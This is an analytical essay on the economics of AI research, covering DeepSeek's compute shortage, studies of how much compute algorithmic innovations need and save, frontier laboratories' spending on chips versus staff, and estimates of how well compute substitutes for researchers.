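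Developers' demand for DeepSeek's low-priced models is putting pressure on its service, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek pushes out ‘faster, leaner’ updated AI model*. In October its servers were down for about five hours, which some experts attributed to a lack of computing power. In November, HK01 reports, DeepSeek limited how much people could use the service, citing insufficient computing power, and shortened the texts they could enter. Some of these customers probably came from other Chinese companies, whose shares fell sharply when V4.1-Flash appeared. Their demand moved from one company's chips to another's, so DeepSeek's trouble overstates the growth in total use.

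Efficiency also makes each chip a better investment, which gives a company a reason to buy more. According to leaked notes from a July 2026 investor meeting, cited by HK01, Liang said that a batch of Nvidia servers paid for itself in about ten months and that he would buy as many chips as he could at a reasonable price. If better software let each server handle twice as many paid requests, the payback time would fall to about five months, unless competition also halved the price per request.

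The same is true of training. DeepSeek became more efficient but used more compute overall, to build a larger model. A rough measure of pre-training compute is the number of active parameters times the number of tokens. By this measure V4-Pro, with 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion tokens, took about three times as much compute as V3. V4.1-Flash took less than half as much as V4-Pro for similar results in DeepSeek's tests, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes the model as a starting point for further scaling.

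Published methods help most the laboratories that have the most chips. If one laboratory has 10,000 chips, another has 100,000, and both adopt a method that doubles what a chip can do, the ratio stays at ten to one, but the gap grows from the equivalent of 90,000 old chips to 180,000. Better hardware can widen the gap further. Zhao and colleagues calculated that V3 could produce at most 67 tokens per second on a system with standard links between servers, and about 1,200 on a newer Nvidia system with much faster links. Nobody had tested the higher figure, but it suggests that DeepSeek's design is worth more to companies that can buy the newer systems, which DeepSeek cannot.

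### What would settle the question

To show that scarcity helped on balance, one would have to compare the efficiency it caused with the compute it took away:

effective compute = chips × work done per chip

If a laboratory loses half its chips and gets 50 percent more work from each of the rest, it has 75 percent of its original effective compute. It is worse off even if its researchers publish excellent papers about the improvement. To break even, it has to double the work per chip, and that doubling should count only gains it would not have made without the shortage.

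The new American limits on renting computing power abroad, in force since 19 November 2026, offer a chance to test whether scarcity causes innovation. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back* cites an analyst's estimate that overseas data centres supplied roughly 30 percent of Chinese companies' AI compute. Some laboratories relied on them heavily, while others mostly used their own chips. If scarcity does cause innovation, the laboratories that lost the most compute should reduce the amount they need for a given score faster than the others. If their efficiency improves at the same rate as before and they release weaker models, or release them later, DeepSeek's gains probably came despite the shortage.

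People in the industry expect delays. Tencent said that reduced access could make a future model take longer to develop, and its president, Martin Lau, told investors, "It sets everyone back in China." The models themselves will be better evidence, but they may take a while to arrive, since V3 came out more than two years after the first export controls.

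## How much computing power better algorithms need

DeepSeek's engineers tried most of their ideas on small models because full-sized tests cost too much. How badly this held them back depends on how much compute it takes to invent a better algorithm, and on whether a method found on a small model helps a large one as much. One 2025 study found that researchers limited to eight chips could have developed about half of the innovations behind two leading models. Another study that year found that most of the measured gain in efficiency came from methods that save far more compute in large training runs than in small ones. These findings are compatible, though they seem to conflict, because a method can take little compute to develop and yet save a lot only in large training runs.

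### What 36 innovations cost to develop

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 pre-training innovations that Meta and DeepSeek used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, including some carried over from earlier versions. For each one, he added up the operations needed to train every model in the paper that introduced it, including models trained only for comparison. He also worked out how many operations per second the researchers' chips could perform together.

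Developing a better algorithm can take very little computing power. The inventors of the Transformer trained all the models in their 2017 paper on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips, using about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations. DeepSeek-V3's pre-training took tens of thousands of times as many. Eight H100 processors could repeat the Transformer experiments in under an hour and a half at full speed, though real training never reaches that speed.

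Nine of the 36 innovations needed a negligible number of operations. Such innovations make chips perform the same calculation faster or with less memory, so a few training steps are enough to test them. Some still require many chips at once. ZeRO, for example, divides a model's parameters, and the other numbers that training keeps for each parameter, among chips so that each chip stores less. It took almost no operations to develop, but its developers used hardware with the capacity of about 50 H100s.

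Barnett then found that capping total operations at the amount used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have ruled out about half of the innovations, as would capping hardware at eight H100s. At an illustrative $30,000 per chip, eight H100s cost $240,000, which a well-funded university department can afford. He concluded that such caps alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival countries. The result was inconvenient for Barnett, who thinks slowing AI progress somewhat for safety is probably worthwhile.

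However, newer innovations use much more compute. Among those that needed more than a negligible number of operations, the number of operations grew about 2.5-fold a year (95 percent confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4), or roughly a hundredfold in five years. Hardware capacity grew 2.1-fold a year. Compute per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold a year, so cheaper chips explain part of this growth but not all of it.

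If these trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will use about 1,000 H100s. At $30,000 each, the funding the Senate committee recommended for the NAIRR pilot would buy about that many.

### Failed experiments and tests at scale

Barnett's figures leave out most failures, because researchers mainly publish what worked. If nine attempts fail for every one that succeeds, and each uses the same amount of computing power, the true total is ten times the published figure. At the growth rate Barnett found, computing power use rises tenfold in about two and a half years, so researchers would have reached the level his trend projects for 2028 in 2025 or 2026. Small laboratories could still develop new methods, but they would fall behind sooner than his trend suggests.

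Barnett's estimates also leave out tests at scale. The first paper on a method often tries it only on small models, and other teams later use much more computing power to find out whether it works on large ones. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 newsletter post by Anson Ho, quotes Alex Paino, who helped pre-train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Barnett started with methods that Meta and DeepSeek had already chosen for large models. Researchers with eight chips might have invented half of those methods, but they could not have known which of their ideas would work in large models.

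Barnett also had no access to the private methods of companies such as OpenAI and Google, and he left out post-training, which includes the reinforcement learning behind R1. But researchers under a cap would run smaller tests and stop bad ones earlier, so his method exaggerates how many innovations a cap would have prevented. The study is good evidence that a useful idea can start on a small machine, but much weaker evidence that a country could develop a leading model's methods on small machines alone.

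### Measuring what a method saves

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a study they later revised, measured how much compute new methods save. They used the *compute-equivalent gain*, the factor by which a better method cuts the compute needed for a given performance:

compute-equivalent gain = compute needed with the old method ÷ compute needed with the new one

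If the old method needs 600 chip-hours and the new one needs 200, the gain is a factor of 3. Earlier studies generally assumed that this factor was the same for small and large training runs, but Gundlach and colleagues allowed it to change with the amount of compute. A *scale-dependent improvement* is a method whose gain grows with compute.

Researchers first took a small modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and replaced its parts with older ones, one at a time. A newer method of encoding each word's position in the text produced a gain of a factor of 1.44. Moving the step that keeps the model's internal numbers within a stable range produced a factor of 1.87, and changes to the learning-speed schedule produced less than 1.05.

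These gains did not multiply. When the researchers put back four older parts together, efficiency fell by a factor of 1.33, rather than the 3.55 implied by the separate results. They compare this to a Model T engine, which would perform even worse in a modern car than in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it. Removing one part at a time therefore exaggerates how much each contributes. Gundlach and colleagues also found that papers introducing a method tend to report larger gains for it than later papers do, so multiplying published gains would overstate progress further.

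### Why the Transformer's advantage grows

The biggest change tested was the switch to the Transformer from the LSTM (long short-term memory network), a leading design for language models before 2017. An LSTM processes text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward, while a Transformer can access any earlier token directly.

Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at a range of sizes and measured their *loss*, which is lower when a model predicts the next token better. A loss of 5.3 is equivalent to choosing among about 200 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 4.4 to choosing among about 80. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4.

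The curves they fitted to the results explain why the gap widens:

loss − 1.9 = A × compute^(−α)

The 1.9 is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute, because nobody can predict text perfectly. A is a constant for each design, and α, which determines how quickly the loss falls, is 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Ten times the compute removes 19 percent of the avoidable loss from a Transformer but only 14 percent from an LSTM. To match the Transformer's 19 percent, the LSTM would need about 24 times the compute:

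10^(0.093 ÷ 0.067) ≈ 24

So whenever the Transformer's compute grows tenfold, its compute-equivalent gain over the LSTM grows by a factor of 2.4. According to the curves, lowering the loss from 5.3 to 4.4 takes 27 times the compute for a Transformer and 98 times for an LSTM, so the gain should grow by a factor of about 3.6. This is close to the measured increase from 7.9 to 29, a factor of 3.7.

### Where a 3,360-fold gain came from

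Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to the size of the largest training runs and estimated that efficiency improved 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023. The switch from the LSTM to an early Transformer accounts for a factor of 352.

A better balance between model size and data accounts for another factor of 3.7. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended that a laboratory with ten times the compute make its model about 5.4 times as large and train it on 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that both should grow by about the same factor, roughly 3.2, a balance now called Chinchilla scaling after DeepMind's model. By the study's formula, switching to this balance reduces the compute needed by a factor of only 1.2 at 10²⁰ operations, but 3.4 at 10²² and 7.3 at 10²³.

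Because the gains multiply, the fair way to divide the total is to compare their logarithms, which add up:

(log 352 + log 3.7) ÷ log 3,360 = (2.55 + 0.57) ÷ 3.53 ≈ 88 percent

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain | Logarithm | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352 | 2.55 | 72% |
| Chinchilla scaling | 3.7 | 0.57 | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6 | 0.41 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 3.53 | 100% |

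"Everything else" includes a factor of 2 for the mixture of experts, a figure Gundlach and colleagues took from other studies. The first version of their paper put the total at 6,930 and the share of the two scale-dependent improvements at 89 percent. The revision halved the total but hardly changed the share.

This affects how to read charts of algorithmic progress. A laboratory could keep its software unchanged but train with ten times as much compute every two years. Its efficiency would appear to rise 2.4-fold each time when compared with an LSTM, but its algorithms would show no progress over its own previous model. Some of the progress that people credit to software researchers may therefore come from bigger data centres making old ideas more valuable.

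### How reliable the extrapolation is

The models in these experiments had at most 29 million parameters, while DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion. The final experiments took three days on eight V100 chips. The LSTM runs used fewer than 10¹⁷ operations, yet the paper's conclusions cover training runs of up to 10²³. Epoch AI calls this "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude", and Ho got the impression from talking to Gundlach that the project was short of compute.

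Small errors in the curves therefore greatly change the estimated total gain. If the gap between the two values of α is 25 percent smaller or larger than estimated, the total ranges from 485 to 35,860, even when the curves match the results at 10¹⁶ operations. The two scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain throughout this range, so their importance is more certain than the total.

The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage because researchers had spent years learning how to scale up Transformers. A similar effort on LSTMs might have narrowed the gap. But other researchers had already found in 2021 that Transformers improve faster with compute than LSTMs on speech, so the pattern probably isn't a quirk of one experiment.

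The study by Gundlach and colleagues may even understate how much algorithmic gains depend on scale. It used a fixed factor of 2 for the gain from a mixture of experts. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026) cites two papers in which that gain keeps growing with compute. One estimates a factor of 7 at 10²² operations, and the other a factor of 20 at only 10²⁰. The estimates differ widely, but both are well above 2.

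### Cheap to find, valuable at scale

By Barnett's count, the Transformer took little computing power to develop, yet it accounts for most of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues estimate. Its inventors could show with eight old chips that it was better, because it already had a large advantage in small experiments. The several-hundredfold gain came later, when companies trained much larger models.

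Barnett counts every innovation equally. If two changes produced most of the gain, losing half of the 36 innovations could remove very little of it or nearly all of it, depending on which half. A cap of eight H100s would have allowed the Transformer, but it might well have prevented the Chinchilla correction, since finding the right balance between model size and training data requires training many models of different sizes.

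The correction also shows how small experiments can mislead. According to later research that Gundlach and colleagues cite, the mistaken advice of 2020 came partly from testing models that were too small. A laboratory limited to 10²⁰ operations would have had little reason to look for the mistake, because fixing it saved little at that scale. Forethought describes a study with the opposite problem, in which removing low-quality text from the training data improved small training runs but made very large ones worse.

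Forethought also argues that more compute makes scale-dependent methods easier to discover. If the Transformer were still unknown in 2026, even a badly built one might beat an LSTM by a factor of 100, compared with a well-built one's 1,000, and researchers could hardly miss it. The argument is plausible for an improvement as large as the Transformer, but nobody has tested it on the smaller ones that researchers usually find.

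The two studies also count different things as progress. FlashAttention, a method on Barnett's list, makes Transformers run faster without reducing the number of operations, so its compute-equivalent gain is 1 however much time it saves. The same would be true of the code DeepSeek wrote to keep its chips busy while they exchanged data. The 3,360-fold total therefore leaves out some of the software work most closely tied to hardware.

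### How fast algorithms improve

The best-known estimate of algorithmic progress comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, who compared 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), they found that the pre-training compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The compute needed therefore fell by a factor of about 2.7 each year, which people usually round to 3. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the study implies a 22,000-fold total gain, over six times their own estimate. They suggest that the difference could come from better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and many small innovations.

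Ho now has doubts about the 2024 estimate, which was based on the assumption that all laboratories had equally good software at any given time. If the laboratories with the most compute also had the best software, the effect of one could be counted as the effect of the other. A critic argues that the true growth rate might be as little as a ninth of the estimate, and in the Epoch AI post Ho calls this argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

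Even so, Ho's best guess for all training, including post-training, is a tenfold improvement each year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. He admits that tenfold seems high, because it implies that DeepSeek-V3 was about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier and had a fairly similar design. He thinks better data and scale-dependent improvements explain much of that gap.

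*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, a September 2026 post on Dwarkesh Patel's website, supports his point about data. The researchers combined model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same period and trained the combinations with up to 10¹⁹ operations. Better data gave a 12-fold gain and better models a 3.7-fold gain. These gains did not multiply either, since together they gave only about a 15-fold gain instead of the 44-fold gain that multiplying them would produce.

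However, the researchers warn against concluding that work on models mattered little. Models and clusters fail in new ways as they grow, and the researchers think model research helped mainly by making it possible to use more compute. Careful data selection may also matter less for large models, which have more capacity to absorb low-quality text.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) includes a figure that suggests faster progress on small models. Better algorithms cut the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's level by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Because this measures time, it also includes gains from faster code.

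| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | about 3× |
| Gundlach and colleagues, revised | Pre-training, extrapolated to large runs, 2012–2023 | about 2.1× |
| *Pretraining progress is mostly data* | Small training runs, 2019–2025 | about 1.6× |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Time to reach GPT-2's level, 2019–2026 | about 2.5× |
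| Epoch AI | All training, best guess | 10× (range 2–50) |

Other summaries give similarly wide ranges. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the rate at 2 to 6, while *The Closing Window* (2026) reports published estimates from 3 to 60. Estimates that agree may not confirm each other. The forum post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that several figures close to 3 measure different things. Some concern the cost of training a model and others the cost of running one.

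For a country with few machines, the most relevant measure is how fast algorithms become more efficient at a fixed amount of compute. Forethought calculated this rate from the higher figures in the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency rose 21,400-fold for laboratories whose compute kept up with the largest training runs. At a constant 10¹⁸ operations, it rose 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months instead of every 7. Both figures depend on the same long extrapolation, but even the slower rate is fast by the standards of most industries.

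### Researchers without machines, and machines without researchers

A country that pays for researchers but not machines can still produce important ideas and improve data, although testing the improvements takes some compute. But if it publishes an idea like the Transformer, the countries with the largest machines will gain the most from it. If one laboratory has ten times as many chips as another and both use all their chips for training, switching from LSTMs to Transformers increases the larger laboratory's advantage from tenfold to the equivalent of 24-fold.

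A country without large machines would do better if it mainly wanted wide adoption of AI. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), a study of models that do not use step-by-step reasoning, found that the compute needed to reach modest levels of performance fell by a factor of up to 8,000 over the period it covered. At the frontier, training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold, while algorithmic improvements shared across the industry added a factor of only 7.5. The country could therefore build small, cheap models that are good enough for many businesses, but it would struggle to build the best ones.

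A country that buys machines and neglects researchers can still use published methods, such as the Transformer, for free. But it needs people who can make those methods work, and *Secret Sauce* found that some developers needed up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same performance. If a country has ten times as many chips as its rival but its developers need 20 times as much compute, it has half the rival's effective compute. A country that neglects researchers also depends on other countries to keep publishing, which American companies now do less.

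These findings make the third condition for crowding out harder to meet. If an AI data centre takes some researchers away from algorithms, software loses their ideas, but the extra compute makes existing scale-dependent methods more valuable. The number of researchers a laboratory could lose without being worse off depends on how easily compute can replace them.

Public money for academic compute can support both early experiments and tests at scale. The 1,000 chips that the NAIRR money could buy would give 125 research teams eight each, enough for about half of the innovations Barnett listed. If the programme paid for fast links between the chips from the start, researchers could use them separately for most of the year and together for a few weeks to test the most promising ideas on larger models.

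## What frontier laboratories buy: computing power or researchers

Frontier laboratories have to divide their budgets between compute and researchers. Those whose spending is public spend considerably more on compute than on staff, and they use most of their research compute to try out ideas. Economists have used such data to estimate how easily compute replaces researchers, but two versions of the same calculation gave opposite answers.

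### Where the money goes

Epoch AI broke down the spending of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and of MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese laboratories that had to publish detailed accounts when they went public in January 2026. Research compute in this table covers both experiments and the training of released models.

| Millions of dollars (share of total) | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
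|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute | 4,100 (42%) | 142 (45%) | 183 (59%) |
| Compute for serving users | 2,700 (28%) | 38 (12%) | 9 (3%) |
| Staff | 2,900 (30%), including other costs | 48 (15%) | 72 (23%) |
| Other costs | included above | 86 (27%) | 48 (15%) |
| Total | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |

MiniMax spent about three times as much on research compute as on its entire staff, and Z.ai two and a half times as much. The Anthropic column is less reliable because it comes from press reports of the company's projections. Reuters' later report, *Anthropic's IPO filings*, gives actual spending for 2025 as $12.65 billion, including $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure, which lowers compute's share from 70 percent to 58 percent.

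The prospectus also covers the first half of 2026. Anthropic does not publish the full split between research and customers, so the research figures below are estimates from the Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

| Anthropic, billions of dollars | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1.16 | 16.29 |
| All compute and infrastructure | 2.33 | 8.95 |
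| Serving paying customers | 1.02 | 2.38 |
| Free access to Claude, at most | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | 1.20 | 5.93 |

Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold, yet the share of its compute that went to research and internal use rose from about half to two-thirds. The company could have used those chips to serve more customers but chose not to. In China, by contrast, Lin Junyang of Alibaba said that serving customers used up most of the laboratories' scarce compute.

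Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* reports an operating loss of $693 million for the same six months, which implies total spending of about $17 billion, so compute made up a little over half of spending. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a blogger's commentary on the prospectus. The company therefore spent at least $1.1 million per employee on research compute in half a year.

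The figures for OpenAI are larger but come from less reliable sources. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $15 billion on research and development in 2025, including $8.3 billion on compute, $4.6 billion on staff and about $1 billion on data. The staff figure depends on the assumption that 60 percent of pay goes to research.

Five months later, the journalist Zitron obtained OpenAI's audited accounts and published them in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (2026). He says the Financial Times verified them. Jacobs, in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*, reports that the accounts show research and development spending of $19.18 billion in 2025, up from $7.81 billion in 2024. OpenAI paid $10.59 billion of the 2025 total to Microsoft, which rents it computing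 power. Sevilla and colleagues' total was too low, but the leaked accounts also suggest that compute takes more than half of research and development spending.

### Why experiments use most of the research compute

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent $5 billion on research compute and $1.8 billion on compute for its users in 2024. The $5 billion consists of $3 billion that OpenAI classed as training and an estimated $2 billion that it classed as research. Press reports gave $1 billion for research, but OpenAI was spreading that cost over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years and so doubled the figure. The underlying documents date from September 2024, so they include projections for the last months of the year.

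Final training runs accounted for only about $500 million of the $5 billion. One of these runs produced GPT-4.5, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 processors for 90 to 165 days on it. With 60,000 processors running for 120 days at $2 per processor-hour, all within Epoch AI's ranges, that run would have cost about $346 million.

Denain and Wu (2026) found in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that final training runs took 12.3 percent of research compute spending at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax, both Chinese companies, compared with 9.6 percent at OpenAI. The rest went to experiments, generating training data and models that the companies never released.

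Experiments can cost more than the final training run, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the final run costs $100 million. Researchers first test 1,000 ideas on models that need a thousandth of that compute. Each test takes two runs, one with the idea and one without, and costs $200,000, for a total of $200 million. They then test the best 50 ideas at a fiftieth of full scale, at $4 million per pair of runs, which costs another $200 million. Five rehearsals at a tenth of full scale add $50 million. The laboratory has then spent $450 million before the final run, which makes up 18 percent of its total research compute.

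Most of this spending is software research, although it looks like hardware spending from outside. When Microsoft buys servers and rents them to OpenAI, Microsoft records capital expenditure on equipment and OpenAI records research. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $6.8 billion on compute in 2024, about $4.5 billion of it on research other than final training runs. Comparing the technology companies' capital expenditure with "software research" therefore counts some software research as hardware. The amount is uncertain, because generating data or training an unreleased model may do little to improve algorithms.

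These are also shares of spending. Experiments account for a smaller share of the calculations, because chips used for experiments often sit idle while engineers fix a failed job or decide what to try next, whereas laboratories keep their chips busy during a final training run.

A laboratory behind the frontier should need fewer experiments, because it can copy what worked elsewhere. MiniMax's larger share for final training runs fits this, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. MiniMax's figure also depends heavily on an uncertain estimate for its Hailuo video models. Excluding Hailuo's final training runs lowers the share to about 12 percent, but this understates it, because the total still includes Hailuo's experiments. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive. If followers can skip most experiments, a country with few chips can catch up for much less than it would cost to lead.

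### Does a large compute budget mean that compute is the bottleneck?

A laboratory that spends twice as much on chips as on people may still be as short of people as of chips. If it can buy as much of both as it likes, it will move money between them until the last dollar spent on either adds the same amount to research. At that point, each input's share of the budget shows how strongly research responds to it. Cunningham and colleagues use this rule to turn spending into estimates of research effort, meaning the combined contribution of people and compute:

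growth in research effort ≈ compute's share × growth in compute + staff's share × growth in staff

Sevilla and colleagues' figures for OpenAI give compute a share of 55 percent and staff a share of 31 percent. Under the formula, 10 percent more compute would raise research effort by about 5.5 percent, and 10 percent more staff by about 3 percent. But the extra compute would cost $830 million and the extra staff $460 million, so a dollar buys about the same amount of research either way.

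The rule fails if a laboratory cannot get all the chips it wants. Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that it had "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment" because customers wanted more than it could supply. It uses the same machines for research and for serving customers, so a shortage in one affects the other. It bought capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. At the end of June 2026 it had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, so a lack of money was not what limited its chip supply that summer.

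Anthropic's statement that its customers want more than it can provide is good evidence for the argument that compute limits AI research. If Anthropic would have paid more for extra chips than they cost, compute's share of its budget understates how useful more compute would be. But a company about to sell shares has a reason to mention excess demand, and it isn't clear from the statement whether Anthropic's researchers were waiting for machines.

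Pay suggests that researchers are scarce too. OpenAI awarded its employees $6 billion in stock in 2025. It had about 3,000 employees at mid-year, so that is roughly $2 million each, on top of an average base salary of about $310,000. If computing power were the only constraint, OpenAI would have little reason to pay so much for additional researchers. It may be paying partly to keep people away from rivals, but it evidently does not think it has more researchers than it can use.

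### Two answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well compute replaces researchers. They wanted to know whether AI systems that do research could speed up AI progress without more chips, but their method applies equally to a laboratory that loses researchers and gains compute.

They start with a *production function*, a formula for how much research effort a laboratory gets from its inputs:

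effort = [γ × compute^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × researchers^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The weight γ determines how important compute is relative to researchers. The *elasticity of substitution*, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input replaces the other. When σ is above 1, they are substitutes. When it is below 1, they are complements, so having plenty of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. At 0, they work only in a fixed proportion, like bicycle frames and wheels. More effort makes algorithms improve faster, although the full model allows for ideas becoming harder to find and for researchers duplicating each other's work.

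Nobody can observe σ directly, so Whitfill and Wu inferred it from what laboratories did when prices changed:

log(compute ÷ researchers) = constant + σ × log(pay ÷ price of compute)

If researchers become twice as expensive relative to compute and σ is 2.58, a laboratory will use about six times as much compute per researcher (2 to the power of 2.58). If σ is 0, it will keep the same mix however expensive researchers become.

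The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, with 27 observations, each for one laboratory in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff over the period, and laboratories used far more of it per employee. The estimated elasticity of substitution (σ) was 2.58, so compute and researchers looked like good substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu then changed one assumption. As a laboratory's largest models grow, it may need larger experiments to learn anything useful about them. In the second version, researchers therefore work with a number of experiments near full scale, and not with raw compute:

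experiments = constant × experimental compute ÷ training compute

A laboratory that doubles both its experimental compute and the training compute of its models can run no more near-full-scale experiments than before. These experiments also became more expensive relative to researchers' pay, even though each calculation became cheaper. The version of the model based on them gave an estimated elasticity of substitution between experiments and researchers of −0.10. The model does not allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, the value at which the two are perfect complements.

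### What the estimates mean for a lost researcher

Suppose compute and researchers have equal weight and each starts at 1. With an elasticity of 2.58, doubling the researchers at fixed compute gives

(½ × 1 + ½ × 2^0.61)^(1/0.61) ≈ 1.47

so research effort rises by 47 percent. With an elasticity of 0, it does not rise at all, because the new researchers have nothing to run their experiments on. The table adds two further estimates that Whitfill and Wu obtained when they varied the first calculation.

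| Elasticity | Source of the estimate | Effort with twice the researchers | Effort with ten times the researchers | Extra compute needed to replace a tenth of the researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | Raw compute | 1.47 | 4.6 | 10% |
| 1.49 | Raw compute, data from 2020 on | 1.44 | 3.9 | 11% |
| 0.89 | Raw compute, prices calculated differently | 1.40 | 2.9 | 11% |
| 0 | Experiments near full scale | 1 | 1 | No amount is enough |

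The elasticity makes little difference when a laboratory loses only a modest share of its researchers. Whether it is 2.58 or 0.89, a laboratory that loses a tenth of its researchers needs 10 or 11 percent more compute to make up for them. If compute had twice the weight of researchers, the laboratory would need only about 5 percent more. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2025, a pace at which it grows by 11 percent in about four weeks. The loss could still do harm, because most of that growth would have happened anyway, and the third condition for crowding out counts only the compute that the hardware programme itself adds.

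An elasticity near 0 changes the answer, because extra chips and extra researchers are then useless without each other. People who think compute is the bottleneck often cite this complementarity in their favour, but it means that researchers can be the bottleneck too. If a laboratory has just enough people to use its machines, losing a tenth of those people cuts its research effort by a tenth, and buying more chips will not make up the loss. Only a laboratory whose researchers are already waiting for machines can lose some without slowing its research, and OpenAI's pay makes it hard to believe that it is in this position.

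So a low elasticity is a reason to keep spending on hardware and people in balance rather than to favour hardware, because a badly balanced programme wastes more money when the elasticity is low.

### How far to trust the numbers

The most serious problem is that Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for experimental compute. They took a press report that OpenAI spent one dollar on research compute for every three on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to all four laboratories in every year. This is a problem for the first version only if the ratio changed over time. The second version uses the ratio as the number of experiments, so that number never changes. They acknowledge in a footnote that the second estimate "could be badly wrong" for this reason.

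The fixed ratio also puts nearly the same data on both sides of the equation. The second version models experimental compute per employee as a function of prices and training compute. Since the study sets experimental compute at a third of training compute, the two rise together whatever the laboratories did. That leaves little variation for prices to explain and tends to push the elasticity toward 0.

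Whitfill and Wu give one argument for preferring the second version. If the first were correct, adding training compute to it should not have changed the result, but it did. With a fixed ratio, however, the result would probably have changed anyway, so the argument is weak.

Denain and Wu's later figures suggest that the earlier study's ratio may be far too low. That study assumed that spending on everything except final runs was one-third of the cost of those runs. The later figures imply that it was about nine times the cost at OpenAI, seven times at Z.ai and three and a half times at MiniMax. The error would do no harm if it were the same factor every year, but nobody outside the laboratories knows whether it was.

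The pay data are weak too. Financial statements cover DeepMind until 2023 and OpenAI only from 2016 to 2018. Whitfill and Wu filled the gaps with job advertisements, visa records and salary websites, and assumed that salary was always 40 percent of total pay. Salary and stock figures for OpenAI in 2025, after the study's period, imply a share closer to 13 percent. If stock's share of pay was already growing before 2025, researchers' pay rose faster than the study recorded, and the true elasticity in the first version is lower than 2.58. But the weak pay data can't explain why the two versions disagree, because Whitfill and Wu still got 2.30 and −0.01 when they used only DeepMind, which has the best figures.

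They say all their checks gave qualitatively similar results, which slightly overstates the agreement. When they calculated compute prices differently, the first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which would make compute and research labour weak complements instead of substitutes. With so few observations, 0.89 is statistically indistinguishable from 1, the border between substitutes and complements. The table shows why the difference matters little for small changes in staff, but it matters a great deal for anyone who expects a tenfold increase in research labour.

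Better data would not settle whether experiments must grow with the largest models. That probably depends on the kind of research. Eight chips were enough to test the Transformer, but testing whether a new design will stay stable in a trillion-parameter model requires a very large machine.

Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, now call the 2025 findings inconclusive, which is fair. The study sets out the question well, but neither of its estimates, 2.58 and 0, is reliable enough to justify moving people or money from one side to the other.

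### When compute does the research

Whitfill and Wu assumed that AI systems did no research before 2025. But by 2026, laboratories were using compute to replace some of their researchers' work as well as to run experiments. An engineer can ask an AI agent to write the code for an experiment, run it, check for errors and report the results. The agent runs on the same kinds of chips as the experiment.

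The laboratories' own figures suggest that this work is growing fast:

- OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for running coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months.
- In a survey that Anthropic published in April 2026, its technical staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive.
- Anthropic also says that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
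- When Anthropic compared research decisions by people and by its Mythos Preview model, the model's were better 64 percent of the time. Claude models from 2025 had managed 50 percent.

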